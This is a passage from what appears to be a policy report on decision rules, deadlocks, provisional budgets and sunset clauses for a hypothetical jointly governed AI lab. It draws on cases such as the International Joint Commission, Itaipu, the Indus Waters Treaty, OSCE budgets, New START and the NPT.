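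A third member also limits how much a member can demand for its vote. Suppose A needs one more vote for a data centre that is worth 10 to A and would cost B or C 2 to accept. If B demands 6 for its vote, A can offer C 3 instead, and competition between B and C pushes the price down towards 2. Without C, neither A nor B can turn to anyone else, and they have more to argue about because B can ask for anything up to 10 and A can offer as little as 2.

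### The International Joint Commission

The border between the United States and Canada runs through four of the Great Lakes and crosses many rivers. In the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909, the United States and Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign relations, created the International Joint Commission (IJC) to deal with disputes over these waters. Each country appoints three of the six commissioners. The IJC approves or rejects dams and other works that would change water levels across the border, and these decisions are binding. It also investigates questions the governments refer to it, but its reports on these are only advisory.

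Four votes are enough for a decision. Commissioners vote as individuals, so one who disagrees with colleagues from the same country can break a tie. This could not happen in a lab where A and B each cast a single vote worth 50 percent.

If the commissioners split three to three, each side reports separately to its own government, and the two governments try to negotiate a solution. The treaty also lets the governments jointly ask the IJC for a binding decision on any dispute between them, but the US Senate must consent first. If the commissioners tie on such a case, an umpire decides.

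The method for choosing the umpire comes from the 1907 Hague Convention on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The two governments first try to agree on a third country to choose the umpire. If they can't, each picks a different country, and those two countries choose the umpire together. If the two countries have not agreed within two months, each names two candidates and the umpire is drawn by lot. This is a useful model for a two-member lab, because disagreement over the candidates cannot block the appointment.

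By most accounts, the governments have never used the binding procedure. Both must consent to it after the dispute has arisen, and a government that expects to lose has little reason to agree.

### Why the commissioners rarely split

The IJC has handled more than 100 cases, and by the usual counts its commissioners have split along national lines in only a handful. One of these cases concerned the Waterton and Belly rivers, which flow from Montana into Alberta. In the 1950s the commissioners could not agree on how to divide the water and sent separate reports to their governments. The governments did not agree either, so Canada went on using the water that reached it. The default favoured the downstream country because Montana had not built the works to divert the rivers.

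In other cases commissioners have opposed projects in their own country. In 1977 the IJC advised against building the parts of the Garrison irrigation project in North Dakota that would have affected Manitoba. In 1988 it advised against a proposed coal mine in British Columbia that threatened a river flowing into Montana. Commissioners from both countries supported both reports.

Several features of the IJC encourage this. Commissioners sign a declaration that they will act impartially, and by custom their governments do not instruct them. Before they take a position, a technical board with equal numbers of members from each country usually investigates and tries to agree on the facts. Each country is also upstream on some rivers and downstream on others, so a principle that works against Canada on one river may protect it on another.

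The low number of splits also reflects which cases reach the IJC. The treaty lets one government refer a question for advice, but by custom the two governments refer questions jointly, so either can keep a difficult subject from the commission. For example, Canada resisted a joint referral on pollution from coal mines in British Columbia's Elk Valley for years and agreed to one only in 2024. In 2018 the American commissioners had complained to the State Department that their Canadian colleagues would not endorse a report on selenium, a pollutant from the mines that can harm fish.

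Even when the commissioners agree, governments may reject their advice. In 1931 the IJC unanimously recommended that Canada pay $350,000 for damage in Washington State caused by fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Washington farmers thought this was too little, and the US government rejected the recommendation. The two countries then set up a special tribunal, which gave its final decision in 1941.

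A two-member lab could copy some of this. Each state could appoint three directors with individual votes, and a joint technical team could test a model before the directors took a position. But a government that sees the model as a weapon is likely to tell its directors how to vote, and the board would then in effect have only two votes again.

### Itaipu: a deadlock while the turbines keep running

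Brazil and Paraguay own the Itaipu hydroelectric dam on their border in equal halves. Each appoints half of the governing board and half of the executive directors, and there is no outside tie-breaker. Under their 1973 treaty, they must settle disputes through diplomacy, and a dispute must not delay or interrupt the plant's construction or operation. The treaty therefore makes continuation the default outcome.

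Each country is entitled to half of the electricity, but Paraguay needs much less and sells the rest to Brazil. The tariff has to cover the plant's costs, including its construction debt. As the plant paid off the last of this debt in February 2023, the two countries began to argue over who should benefit. Brazil wanted a lower tariff for its consumers, while Paraguay wanted a higher one because the plant's surplus pays for social and development projects in both countries.

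An example shows why Brazil and Paraguay disagree about the tariff. Suppose a higher tariff raises an extra $100 million, of which Brazilian customers pay $80 million and Paraguayan customers $20 million. If each government controls half of the money, Paraguay gains $30 million overall and Brazil loses $30 million.

Itaipu's tariff had been $22.60 per kilowatt of monthly capacity for more than a decade. Brazil and Paraguay agreed on $20.75 for 2022 only in August of that year, and in April 2023 they agreed on $16.71. They then deadlocked over the 2024 tariff. Without an approved budget, Itaipu delayed payments to suppliers and staff early that year, but it kept the turbines running. Stopping them would have hurt both countries, since Itaipu supplies most of Paraguay's electricity and nearly a tenth of Brazil's.

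In May 2024 Brazil and Paraguay compromised on an Itaipu tariff of $19.28 for 2024 to 2026, to be followed by a lower tariff based on costs. Paraguay got a higher tariff, and Brazil agreed to use part of its own share of Itaipu's money to keep its consumers' bills from rising, which left it less to spend on other projects.

The larger negotiation, over the treaty's financial terms, has gone less well. These terms became open to revision in August 2023, 50 years after the treaty took effect, and the governments missed their target of revising them by the end of 2024. In spring 2025 Brazilian media reported that Brazil's intelligence agency had hacked Paraguayan officials to learn their position on the tariff. Brazil's government blamed the previous government, but Paraguay suspended the talks. The two countries agreed in late 2025 to resume them but ended the year without new terms, leaving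 the old ones in force.

### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan have more ways to break a tie than Brazil and Paraguay, but they are in a much worse deadlock. Their 1960 treaty, which the World Bank helped to negotiate, gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan most of the water of the three western ones. India, which is upstream, may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if it follows the treaty's limits on their design.

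India and Pakistan each appoint one member of the Permanent Indus Commission, which handles questions first. If the two commissioners disagree on certain technical matters, a neutral expert can give a binding answer. Other disputes can go to a seven-member Court of Arbitration. Either country can start these procedures without the other's consent. If the countries cannot agree on who should lead the court, they draw lots to decide whether the UN Secretary-General or the World Bank's president will choose.

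The procedures worked when both countries took part. A neutral expert settled a dispute over India's Baglihar dam in 2007, and a court ruled in 2013 that India could divert water for its Kishenganga plant if it left a minimum flow in the river.

The Indus Waters Treaty's procedures for settling disputes began to fail over the design of the Kishenganga and Ratle hydroelectric plants. In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court and India asked for a neutral expert. The World Bank, which had a role in appointing both, paused the two requests for years and then let them go ahead together in 2022. India argued that the treaty did not allow parallel proceedings and refused to appear before the court, but it took part in the expert's proceedings. The court and the expert each decided that they had the power to hear the case. A charter with both an expert and a tribunal should therefore specify who decides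 which goes first.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. The treaty has no provision for this, and under its terms it remains in force until both governments agree to end it.

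In June 2025 the Court of Arbitration ruled that India's announcement did not take away the court's power to hear the case. In August it ruled that India must let the western rivers flow to Pakistan, except for the limited uses the treaty allows, and it interpreted the design limits fairly strictly. India rejected both rulings, called the court illegal and stopped taking part in the expert's work.

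Nobody can force India to comply. The World Bank had some leverage in 1960, when it organised a fund of almost $900 million for new canals and dams. In May 2025 its president said its only role was as a facilitator. Pakistan is protected for now mainly because India lacks the reservoirs to hold back most of the western rivers' water. But India can change the timing of some flows and withhold flood data, and it can build more storage over the coming years.

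### Why the three deadlocks went differently

| Body | Who can break a tie | What continues during a deadlock | Who can bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJC | An umpire, if both governments consent first | Existing uses and water rules | Varies from river to river |
| Itaipu | Nobody | Generation, on the old terms | Both countries |
| Indus | An expert or court, at either side's request | India's control of the upstream dams | India, much more easily than Pakistan |

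The three cases suggest that a formal tie-breaker matters less than whether both sides can accept the default. India can wait longer than Pakistan, so a ruling against India changes little unless someone can enforce it. Brazil and Paraguay both need Itaipu's electricity, and neither can run the whole plant without the other. An outside ruling can still help when both sides want the dispute to end, as the Trail tribunal's did.

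It also matters whether a bad decision can be corrected. If Brazil pays too much one year, Paraguay can accept a lower tariff the next. A dam that violates the design limits may stand for a century, so Pakistan has good reason to contest the design. A two-member AI lab would have disputes of both kinds. The members could later change how they divide computing time, but they could not take back released weights.

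Three water disputes are weak evidence about how a joint lab would work, and the hostility between India and Pakistan might have made even a well-designed body fail. But a member that hosts all the computers is in much the same position as an upstream state. A and B could reduce this advantage by placing the training computers in A and the computers that run finished models in B. Each would then control something the other needed, as the United States and Canada do because each is upstream on different rivers. The arrangement would be less stable if A could quickly replace B's computers with its own.

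### The US–China AI dialogue

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not created a body that can deadlock in this way. They agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks and met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a new dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

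Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's version of the agreement. The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House used nearly the same words, as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports, except that it replaced "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither statement gives the dialogue or the channel any power to decide anything. There is no vote, no tie-breaker and no activity that must stop if the two sides disagree. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, has drafted an agreement with a two-member council.)

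The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If one country's AI agent accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, the victim might think it was under deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

But the governments have not explained when they would use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both countries would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical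 staff to the work. Without such rules, a government could keep quiet about an embarrassing accident and claim it had not been serious enough to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention the dialogue or the channel. The next day Trump announced that the two leaders would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

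The most specific result was an understanding on military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The two sides therefore have no agreed text to consult if they later disagree about what "major" or "involvement" means.

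The dialogue's next session was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, had led the previous one in September. It is unclear whether the November session took place or produced anything.

If the talks between the United States and China fail, each country will continue under its own rules, as both do now. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The International Joint Commission's advisory reports do not bind governments either, but its commissioners have joint technical boards to establish the facts. The United States and China have not announced similar boards for AI.

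## Provisional budgets when members cannot agree on money

A joint lab usually needs new permission to spend money every year, even if its charter has no end date. If the members miss the deadline for a new budget, the director may have no authority to pay salaries or electricity bills in January, although nobody proposed closing the lab.

One disputed item can leave the lab without a budget, because members normally vote on the whole budget at once. Suppose the example lab's budget needs two thirds of the votes. A supports a draft with a larger training run, B and C support one with more safety testing, and each draft gets 50 percent. All three members want to guard the model weights and keep the existing models running, but the money for that was in the drafts that failed.

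When members have not agreed on a budget, a provisional budget lets the organisation spend a limited amount without a vote, usually based on the previous year's budget. If there is no provisional budget, managers have to improvise, as Itaipu's did when they kept the turbines running but paid suppliers late.

### The EU's provisional twelfths

Article 315 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU applies when a year begins without a budget. Each month, the EU may spend up to one twelfth of the previous year's amount for each chapter, a part of the budget with its own purpose. If the draft budget for the new year would give a chapter less, the monthly limit is one twelfth of that smaller amount.

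Suppose a chapter had €120 million last year, which allows €10 million a month. If the draft cuts the chapter to €96 million, the limit falls to €8 million a month. If the draft raises it to €180 million, the limit stays at €10 million. A new chapter that had no money last year gets nothing, whatever the draft proposes.

The second limit stops supporters of a programme from using a deadlock to protect it from cuts. It also gives some power to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which writes the draft.

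The EU can sign contracts faster than it can pay for them. It may commit a quarter of last year's amount straight away, plus a twelfth for each month that passes, up to the limit in the draft budget. By the end of March, it could have signed contracts worth €60 million under the €120 million chapter but paid out only €30 million. A lab would need similar freedom to commit money early, because it has to order chips and electricity long before it uses them.

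If a twelfth is not enough, the Council, which represents the national governments, can authorise more on a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament then has 30 days to reduce the extra amount. The statute of the Unified Patent Court, which several EU states share, sets the same two limits. The court's Budget Committee can authorise more than a twelfth of last year's amount. The committee needs three quarters of the votes to adopt a budget but normally decides by simple majority, so it may be able to approve an urgent payment when it cannot pass a budget.

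The EU last used provisional twelfths in 1988. It came close in November 2014, when talks on the 2015 budget failed because the Council and Parliament had tied it to several disputed changes to the 2014 budget. The European Commission warned that provisional twelfths would have "detrimental effects" on important programmes, and the two sides agreed in December. If the Council rejects a text that negotiators from both sides have agreed, Parliament can break the deadlock by adopting the text on its own with a large enough majority, as the European Commission's *The standard annual budget procedure* explains.

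### Five years of monthly budgets at the OSCE

At the OSCE, a provisional budget meant to last a few months lasted more than four years. All 57 members must agree on the budget. If they miss the deadline, the OSCE's *Financial Regulations* (1996) let the organization spend a quarter of the previous budget by the end of March and then one twelfth a month until they agree. The regulations set no end date for this arrangement and no second spending limit based on the proposed new budget.

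The OSCE's members adopted the 2021 budget of €138.2 million only in August 2021, and did not adopt another until 2026. Russia blocked agreement mainly because of the work of the OSCE's human-rights and elections office, according to Stephanie Liechtenstein's *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (2026). Armenia and Azerbaijan also used their vetoes in a dispute over the OSCE's role in the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict. These disputes were about particular activities, but they held up the whole budget.

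Prices kept rising in the meantime. In his October 2025 *Unified budget proposal Presentation to the Permanent Council*, the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, put inflation in Austria, where the OSCE has its headquarters, at 27.4 percent over the period. At Austrian prices, the same budget bought about 22 percent less. Some parts of the organisation had 20 to 30 percent of their posts vacant. The Secretariat was about €2.1 million short and expected trouble paying for electricity, basic IT and language services at official meetings. The members could approve small extra sums, as they had in earlier years, but they had to agree on those too.

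The OSCE also found it hard to change its priorities. Members approve the list of staff posts together with the budget, and Sinirlioğlu complained that managers could not make the cuts governments wanted unless they could move posts. Under the regulations, members must also approve any transfer of money between main programmes. Kantaria (2026), in *Consensus or Collapse?*, adds that monthly budgets made long-term planning difficult.

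New work needed other money, so after the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine closed, the organisation used voluntary donations to start a support programme there in November 2022. Kantaria recommends more voluntary donations, but without conditions that let donors choose how the OSCE spends them. In a joint AI lab, a member could use donations to bypass the budget vote. For example, A could offer to pay for a training run that B and C had refused to fund. The charter should therefore specify whether a donation can pay for work that the members have not approved.

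The deadlock ended after the United States threatened to leave. The Security and Human Rights Monitor reported that in December 2025 the US representative demanded a cut of at least €15 million within a year. On 19 March 2026 the members agreed on a budget of €123.1 million, €15.1 million less than in 2021. The OSCE (2026) announced that more than 100 of its about 2,000 staff would have to leave. Adjusted for Austrian inflation, the new budget was worth roughly 30 percent less than the 2021 budget.

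The OSCE's members agreed again in November, on €123.2 million for 2027. The deal included a temporary pay freeze, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026). According to TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026), Russia's representative said his country joined the consensus because the drafters took account of its comments, and that spending on the institutions it had criticised would stay at the 2026 level. Any member can still block the next budget.

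### The American shutdown of 2025

The US federal government has the opposite default. The Constitution forbids it to spend money that Congress has not approved, so agencies that depend on annual funding must stop most of their work when that funding lapses. The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, then the longest on record.

The law makes an exception for work that protects human life or property. Soldiers, air traffic controllers and border guards kept working, mostly without pay until the shutdown ended, although the administration found other money to pay the soldiers. Social Security pensions continued because they do not need an annual vote, and the Postal Service stayed open because its funding comes mainly from its own revenue. Agencies sent home roughly 670,000 other employees.

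The exceptions did not fully protect nuclear weapons work or air travel. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent home about 1,400 employees and kept fewer than 400, although contractors do most of the work at its sites. Air traffic controllers began to miss shifts, and in November the government ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports. A joint AI lab that relied on unpaid guards and engineers to protect its weights would take a similar risk, and rival companies would be eager to hire those workers.

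The shutdown ended when five senators from the Democratic side changed their votes, joining three who had backed temporary funding from the start. The deal they accepted did not include the health-insurance subsidies the party had demanded. The pressure of the shutdown had produced an agreement, but it funded only a few agencies for the full year and gave the rest of the government another temporary budget, which ran until 30 January 2026.

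### Does automatic funding prolong disputes?

In theory, a provisional budget should prolong deadlock, because members have less reason to compromise if the money keeps coming. The best comparative evidence comes from the American states, which have different defaults. In Wisconsin, the old budget continues until the legislature passes a new one. In Minnesota, a budget dispute closed much of the state government for 20 days in July 2011. The political scientists Carl Klarner, Justin Phillips and Matt Muckler studied several decades of state budgets and found that late budgets were less common where delay hurt politicians more, for instance by shutting down the government.

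That supports the theory, but states share a legal system, and their politicians face voters who notice closed parks and offices. Governments in a joint AI lab might feel much less pressure to agree. During the OSCE's deadlock, the delay mostly hurt the staff and had little effect on the governments that could have ended it.

International experience is also mixed. The EU and the OSCE both continue last year's spending when members cannot agree on a budget, but the EU has not used this rule since 1988, while the OSCE used it for years. The voting rules may explain much of the difference, since no single government can block the EU's annual budget.

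A lapse in funding would probably make a lab's members agree faster, but not necessarily on a good budget. It would also give the most leverage to whichever member minded a closure least. If that were C, it could demand slower development in return for keeping the guards at work.

### Last year's budget and next year's training run

Automatic continuation has a different effect on a lab whose costs rise steeply. Suppose the example lab spent €1.2 billion last year and its next training run would cost €3.6 billion. The members cannot agree on a budget, so the charter lets the lab spend one twelfth of last year's total each month.

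| Purpose | Last year | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training | €720m | €60m |
| Running existing models | €240m | €20m |
| Security and safety | €120m | €10m |
| Everything else | €120m | €10m |
| Total | €1,200m | €100m |

Even if the lab spent a full year of this money on the new run, it would cover only one third of the cost. If the lab had to respect the separate limits, the training money would cover only one fifth. A rule that continues existing spending could therefore keep the current models in service, but it would not let the lab train the next one.

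The gap widens quickly. The next table shows how much of a new frontier run last year's budget would cover, assuming it was just enough for one last year.

| Years since that budget | If the cost doubles every year | If the cost triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 11% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4% |

By comparison, the OSCE's frozen budget could still buy about 78 percent of what it originally bought after four years. The AI figures overstate the damage in one respect, because better chips and methods let a lab train a better model each year for the same money. The lab would probably keep improving, but rivals with growing budgets would pull ahead.

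This gives B and C a second way to stop the October run. Even if the charter let A order training with a simple majority, a two-thirds rule for the budget would let B and C block the funding. Founders who want a simple majority to control training must also let it control the training budget.

A provisional budget is an unreliable way to impose a safety freeze. It would still release €60 million a month for training, which could pay for many smaller runs, and these can be dangerous if methods have improved. Under the EU's second limit, a draft budget with no money for training would reduce the monthly amount to zero, so the official who wrote the draft could stop all training without a vote. It would be safer to keep permission to train separate from permission to spend, and to specify which activities stop in a deadlock.

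Running the existing models could also cost more than last year if more people used them. The lab could charge users and spend the income, much as the Postal Service does, but with enough customers it might then pay for its own training runs. The charter should limit how the lab can spend this income when the members have not passed a budget.

### Multi-year budgets and protected spending

Members can reduce budget deadlocks by voting on money less often. In 1988, the last year the EU used provisional twelfths, its institutions agreed on spending limits for five years. They have negotiated multi-year limits ever since, which leaves them less to disagree about each December. The timing suggests that the longer plans helped, though other changes may have helped too.

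A multi-year plan puts the largest dispute into a single negotiation, where members have more reason to hold out, as in Fearon's model. Members also have to predict costs for the whole period. Sinirlioğlu supports multi-year budgets and automatic increases for inflation at the OSCE. At a lab, an increase of 3 percent a year would help pay staff but would cover almost none of the added cost if a training run tripled in price.

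For a large run, the members could approve the whole cost in advance and release it in stages. A member could then no longer stop a half-finished run just by blocking the annual budget. If B wanted to keep the power to stop the run after a bad safety test, the charter could make each payment depend on the test result.

The OSCE's regulations contain a narrower exception. Managers can sign contracts for the next two years if the goods and services are essential to keep the organisation running and appear in its forecasts. A lab could use a similar rule for electricity, guards and the people who monitor its models.

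Security and safety need stronger protection, because a smaller budget does not reduce the danger. In the example, a reserve of €120 million would pay for both for a year at last year's level. The charter could also let a simple majority, or a security officer whom the members appoint in advance, approve extra money after an attempted theft. However, the charter would have to list the protected activities specifically, or A might describe a new training run as safety research.

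### Members that stop paying

Permission to spend is useless if members do not pay. The OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, has this problem. Russia's unpaid contributions came to about €1 million, or a quarter of the Assembly's budget (Büser 2026, *Report of OSCE PA Treasurer Johan Büser*). The other members did not reach consensus on an increase to cover the gap, and an auditor warned that reserves could fall below a critical level by 2027 or 2028. The OSCE itself was owed €23.9 million at the end of 2025, about 17 percent of a year's budget.

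The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly responded by preparing a smaller default budget. It says that if its governing committee rejected the proposed budget, spending would stay at the previous year's level in euros, with expenses matched to expected income. This should keep the Assembly solvent, but it also lets a country that wants a smaller organisation get one by not paying.

Suppose the example lab's members pay in proportion to their votes. If A withheld its half, the lab would receive only €50 million of its monthly €100 million. After paying for its existing models, security and other costs, it would have €10 million left for training instead of €60 million. If only C withheld its 20 percent, the lab would still have €40 million for training.

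An obvious penalty for a member that does not pay is to suspend its vote. Under the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly when it owes two full years of contributions, unless it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. In a lab with three members, suspension could do more harm than the missed payment. As with excluding a member accused of a breach, suspending B's vote would let A make every major decision alone, while suspending A's would leave B and C in control of a lab that had lost half its income.

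If a member did not already hold a copy of the weights, suspending its access to new models would put pressure on it without changing the balance of votes. The founders could also require each member to deposit a year's contribution in advance. If a government then stopped paying, the lab would not run short of money for a year. In that time the government could change its mind, and the other members could replace its share or plan cuts.

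## Sunset clauses and treaties that expire without renewal

A sunset clause ends a rule, a mandate or a whole organisation on a set date unless the members renew it. A joint AI lab's charter can put such a clause on one mandate, such as permission to train new models, or on the lab itself. Founders often choose a sunset clause when they cannot agree on permanent terms, as the Europeans did when they accepted Intelsat's interim agreement.

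### Who has to act before the end date

Suppose the example lab's permission to train new models expires at the end of 2028. The renewal rule determines which members can let it lapse.

| Renewal rule | If nobody acts | Who can end the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date, no renewal procedure | It ends | Any member that refuses to sign a new agreement |
| Renewal by unanimous vote | It ends | Any member |
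| Renewal by two thirds of the votes | It ends | A alone, or B and C together |
| Automatic renewal unless a member objects | It continues | Any member |
| Automatic renewal unless two thirds vote to end it | It continues | A together with B or C |

C can end all training alone whether renewal has to be unanimous or is automatic unless a member objects. If renewal needs C's vote, hesitant ministers must defend a yes vote in parliament, and a cabinet crisis in December could end permission to train by accident. If renewal is automatic, they can stay silent, as Greece did over Kosovo.

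Founders can also schedule the renewal decision long before the treaty expires. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada took effect in 2020 for 16 years. After six years, each government must say whether it wants to extend the agreement for another 16. If one refuses, they meet every year to try again, and the agreement stays in force for the remaining ten years. A refusal therefore puts pressure on the others without immediately disrupting trade.

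A survival clause keeps some duties in force after the rest of an agreement has ended or a member has left. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, a state that leaves must go on protecting existing investments for 20 years. Italy left at the start of 2016, but in 2022 a tribunal ordered it to pay the British oil company Rockhopper about €190 million for refusing an offshore drilling permit. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the survival clause. A lab would need similar clauses for secrecy and for guarding model weights, because otherwise a member with a copy of the weights could publish it once the charter expired.

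### How New START ran out

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The text in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* set a term of ten years from 2011 and let the two countries extend it by "no more than five years".

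The United States and Russia nearly let New START lapse in 2021. The first Trump administration wanted to include China, tighten verification and cover shorter-range tactical weapons, but its talks with Russia broke down, as The Moscow Times (2021) reported. Joe Biden became president on 20 January, and the two governments agreed to extend the treaty for the full five years on 3 February, two days before the deadline. On the usual reading, also given in TASS's *FACTBOX*, the treaty allowed only one extension. To keep the limits after 5 February 2026, the two countries needed a new treaty or an informal promise.

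In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry said the day before the treaty expired that it had received no formal answer. A Reuters account in Internazionale's *Russia says it won’t breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026) says Trump declined the offer. On either account, the United States did not promise to keep the limits.

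Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had also discussed an informal understanding to keep the limits for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that the negotiators had talked about arms control but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere" (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). The negotiators announced no such understanding.

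US officials argued that expiry was better than renewal on the old terms. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate", as quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), and pointed to China's growing arsenal and Russia's tactical weapons. China has refused to join talks while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The deadline could not force the United States to agree because its government thought it would lose little if the treaty expired.

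### Limits without inspections

Six days after New START expired, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did. The United States has made no matching commitment and has prepared to exceed them. Its air force is ready to put several warheads on each land-based missile if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The Pentagon is also reviewing the size of its strategic forces (Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). Outside government, Amato (2026) argues in *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* for roughly 2,400 deployed warheads, about 55 percent more than the treaty allowed.

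Neither side seems to have broken the limits in the first six months. In August Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, knew of no American breach, and the two governments were not negotiating, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. At the Shenzhen summit in November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

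It is difficult to be sure that the limits still hold, because the means of checking them disappeared well before the treaty did.

| Date | What stopped |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Inspections, because of the pandemic. They never resumed |
| August 2022 | Access to Russian sites. Russia said sanctions kept its own inspectors from reaching American ones |
| February 2023 | Russia's participation, including its data exchanges. The United States later withheld its own data |
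| February 2026 | The legal limits |

New START had allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could pick one missile and count the warheads on it, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warned in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that each side might now add hundreds of warheads for fear that the other was doing so.

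A joint AI lab would have a similar problem if a limit on training expired and the members promised informally to keep to it. One member could see that another's data centre was using a lot of electricity, but not whether it was training a new model or running an old one. A survival clause could keep inspectors and usage records in place for a year or two after the limit ended. A member could still refuse access, as Russia did when it stopped inspections while New START was in force.

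An expired arrangement can also be hard to restart because the people who ran it leave. The Federation of American Scientists notes that funding cuts at the State Department and two other agencies have made the United States less able to carry out a successor to New START, even if relations with Russia improve.

### How the NPT became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being but requires them to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other parties promise not to acquire such weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty with no end date. Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever before they had seen how the treaty worked. The final text therefore called for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide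 whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

The parties could not choose immediate expiry, and no single country could block a decision, so opponents of a permanent treaty had to win over a majority. By the time the conference met in New York in April 1995, they were losing. Canada collected signatures for indefinite extension from well over half of the parties. Indonesia and ten other countries instead proposed extending the treaty for successive 25-year periods, which would have kept a renewal date.

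The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, avoided calling a vote because he feared that a divided result would weaken the losers' commitment to the treaty. The parties also hadn't settled whether the ballot should be secret. He instead negotiated a package with a small group of influential states. Its central decision stated that a majority existed for indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely. States that disliked this outcome only had to accept that the majority existed. On 11 May, the conference adopted the package without a vote. Iran, Syria and Malaysia were among those that objected afterwards, but none of them forced a vote.

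The supporters of indefinite extension made several promises in return.

| Promise in 1995 | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 | Countries signed one from 1996, but it is still not in force |
| Talks on banning the production of material for nuclear weapons | No treaty |
| "Systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons | Large American and Russian cuts at first, but no legal limits since New START |
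| Efforts to create a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | No zone |
| Stronger reviews of the treaty every five years | Four of six conferences failed to agree on a substantive final document |

None of these promises was a condition of the extension, so the treaty stayed permanent whether or not the nuclear powers kept them.

### Reviews without a renewal date

The latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026, after four weeks, with no agreed document, the third failure in a row. The United States and Iran had argued throughout about Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli attacks on it, but the chair did not say who had blocked agreement (WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026)). Negotiators had already weakened the text, including by removing a call for the United States and Russia to begin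 talks on a successor to New START (Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026)).

The loss of the renewal date does not explain these failures very well. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. A renewal date would not have settled the war in Ukraine or the dispute with Iran. Two of the four reviews before 1995 also failed, when the 25-year decision still lay ahead. The 2000 review succeeded and produced 13 steps towards disarmament, five years after the non-nuclear states had given up the date.

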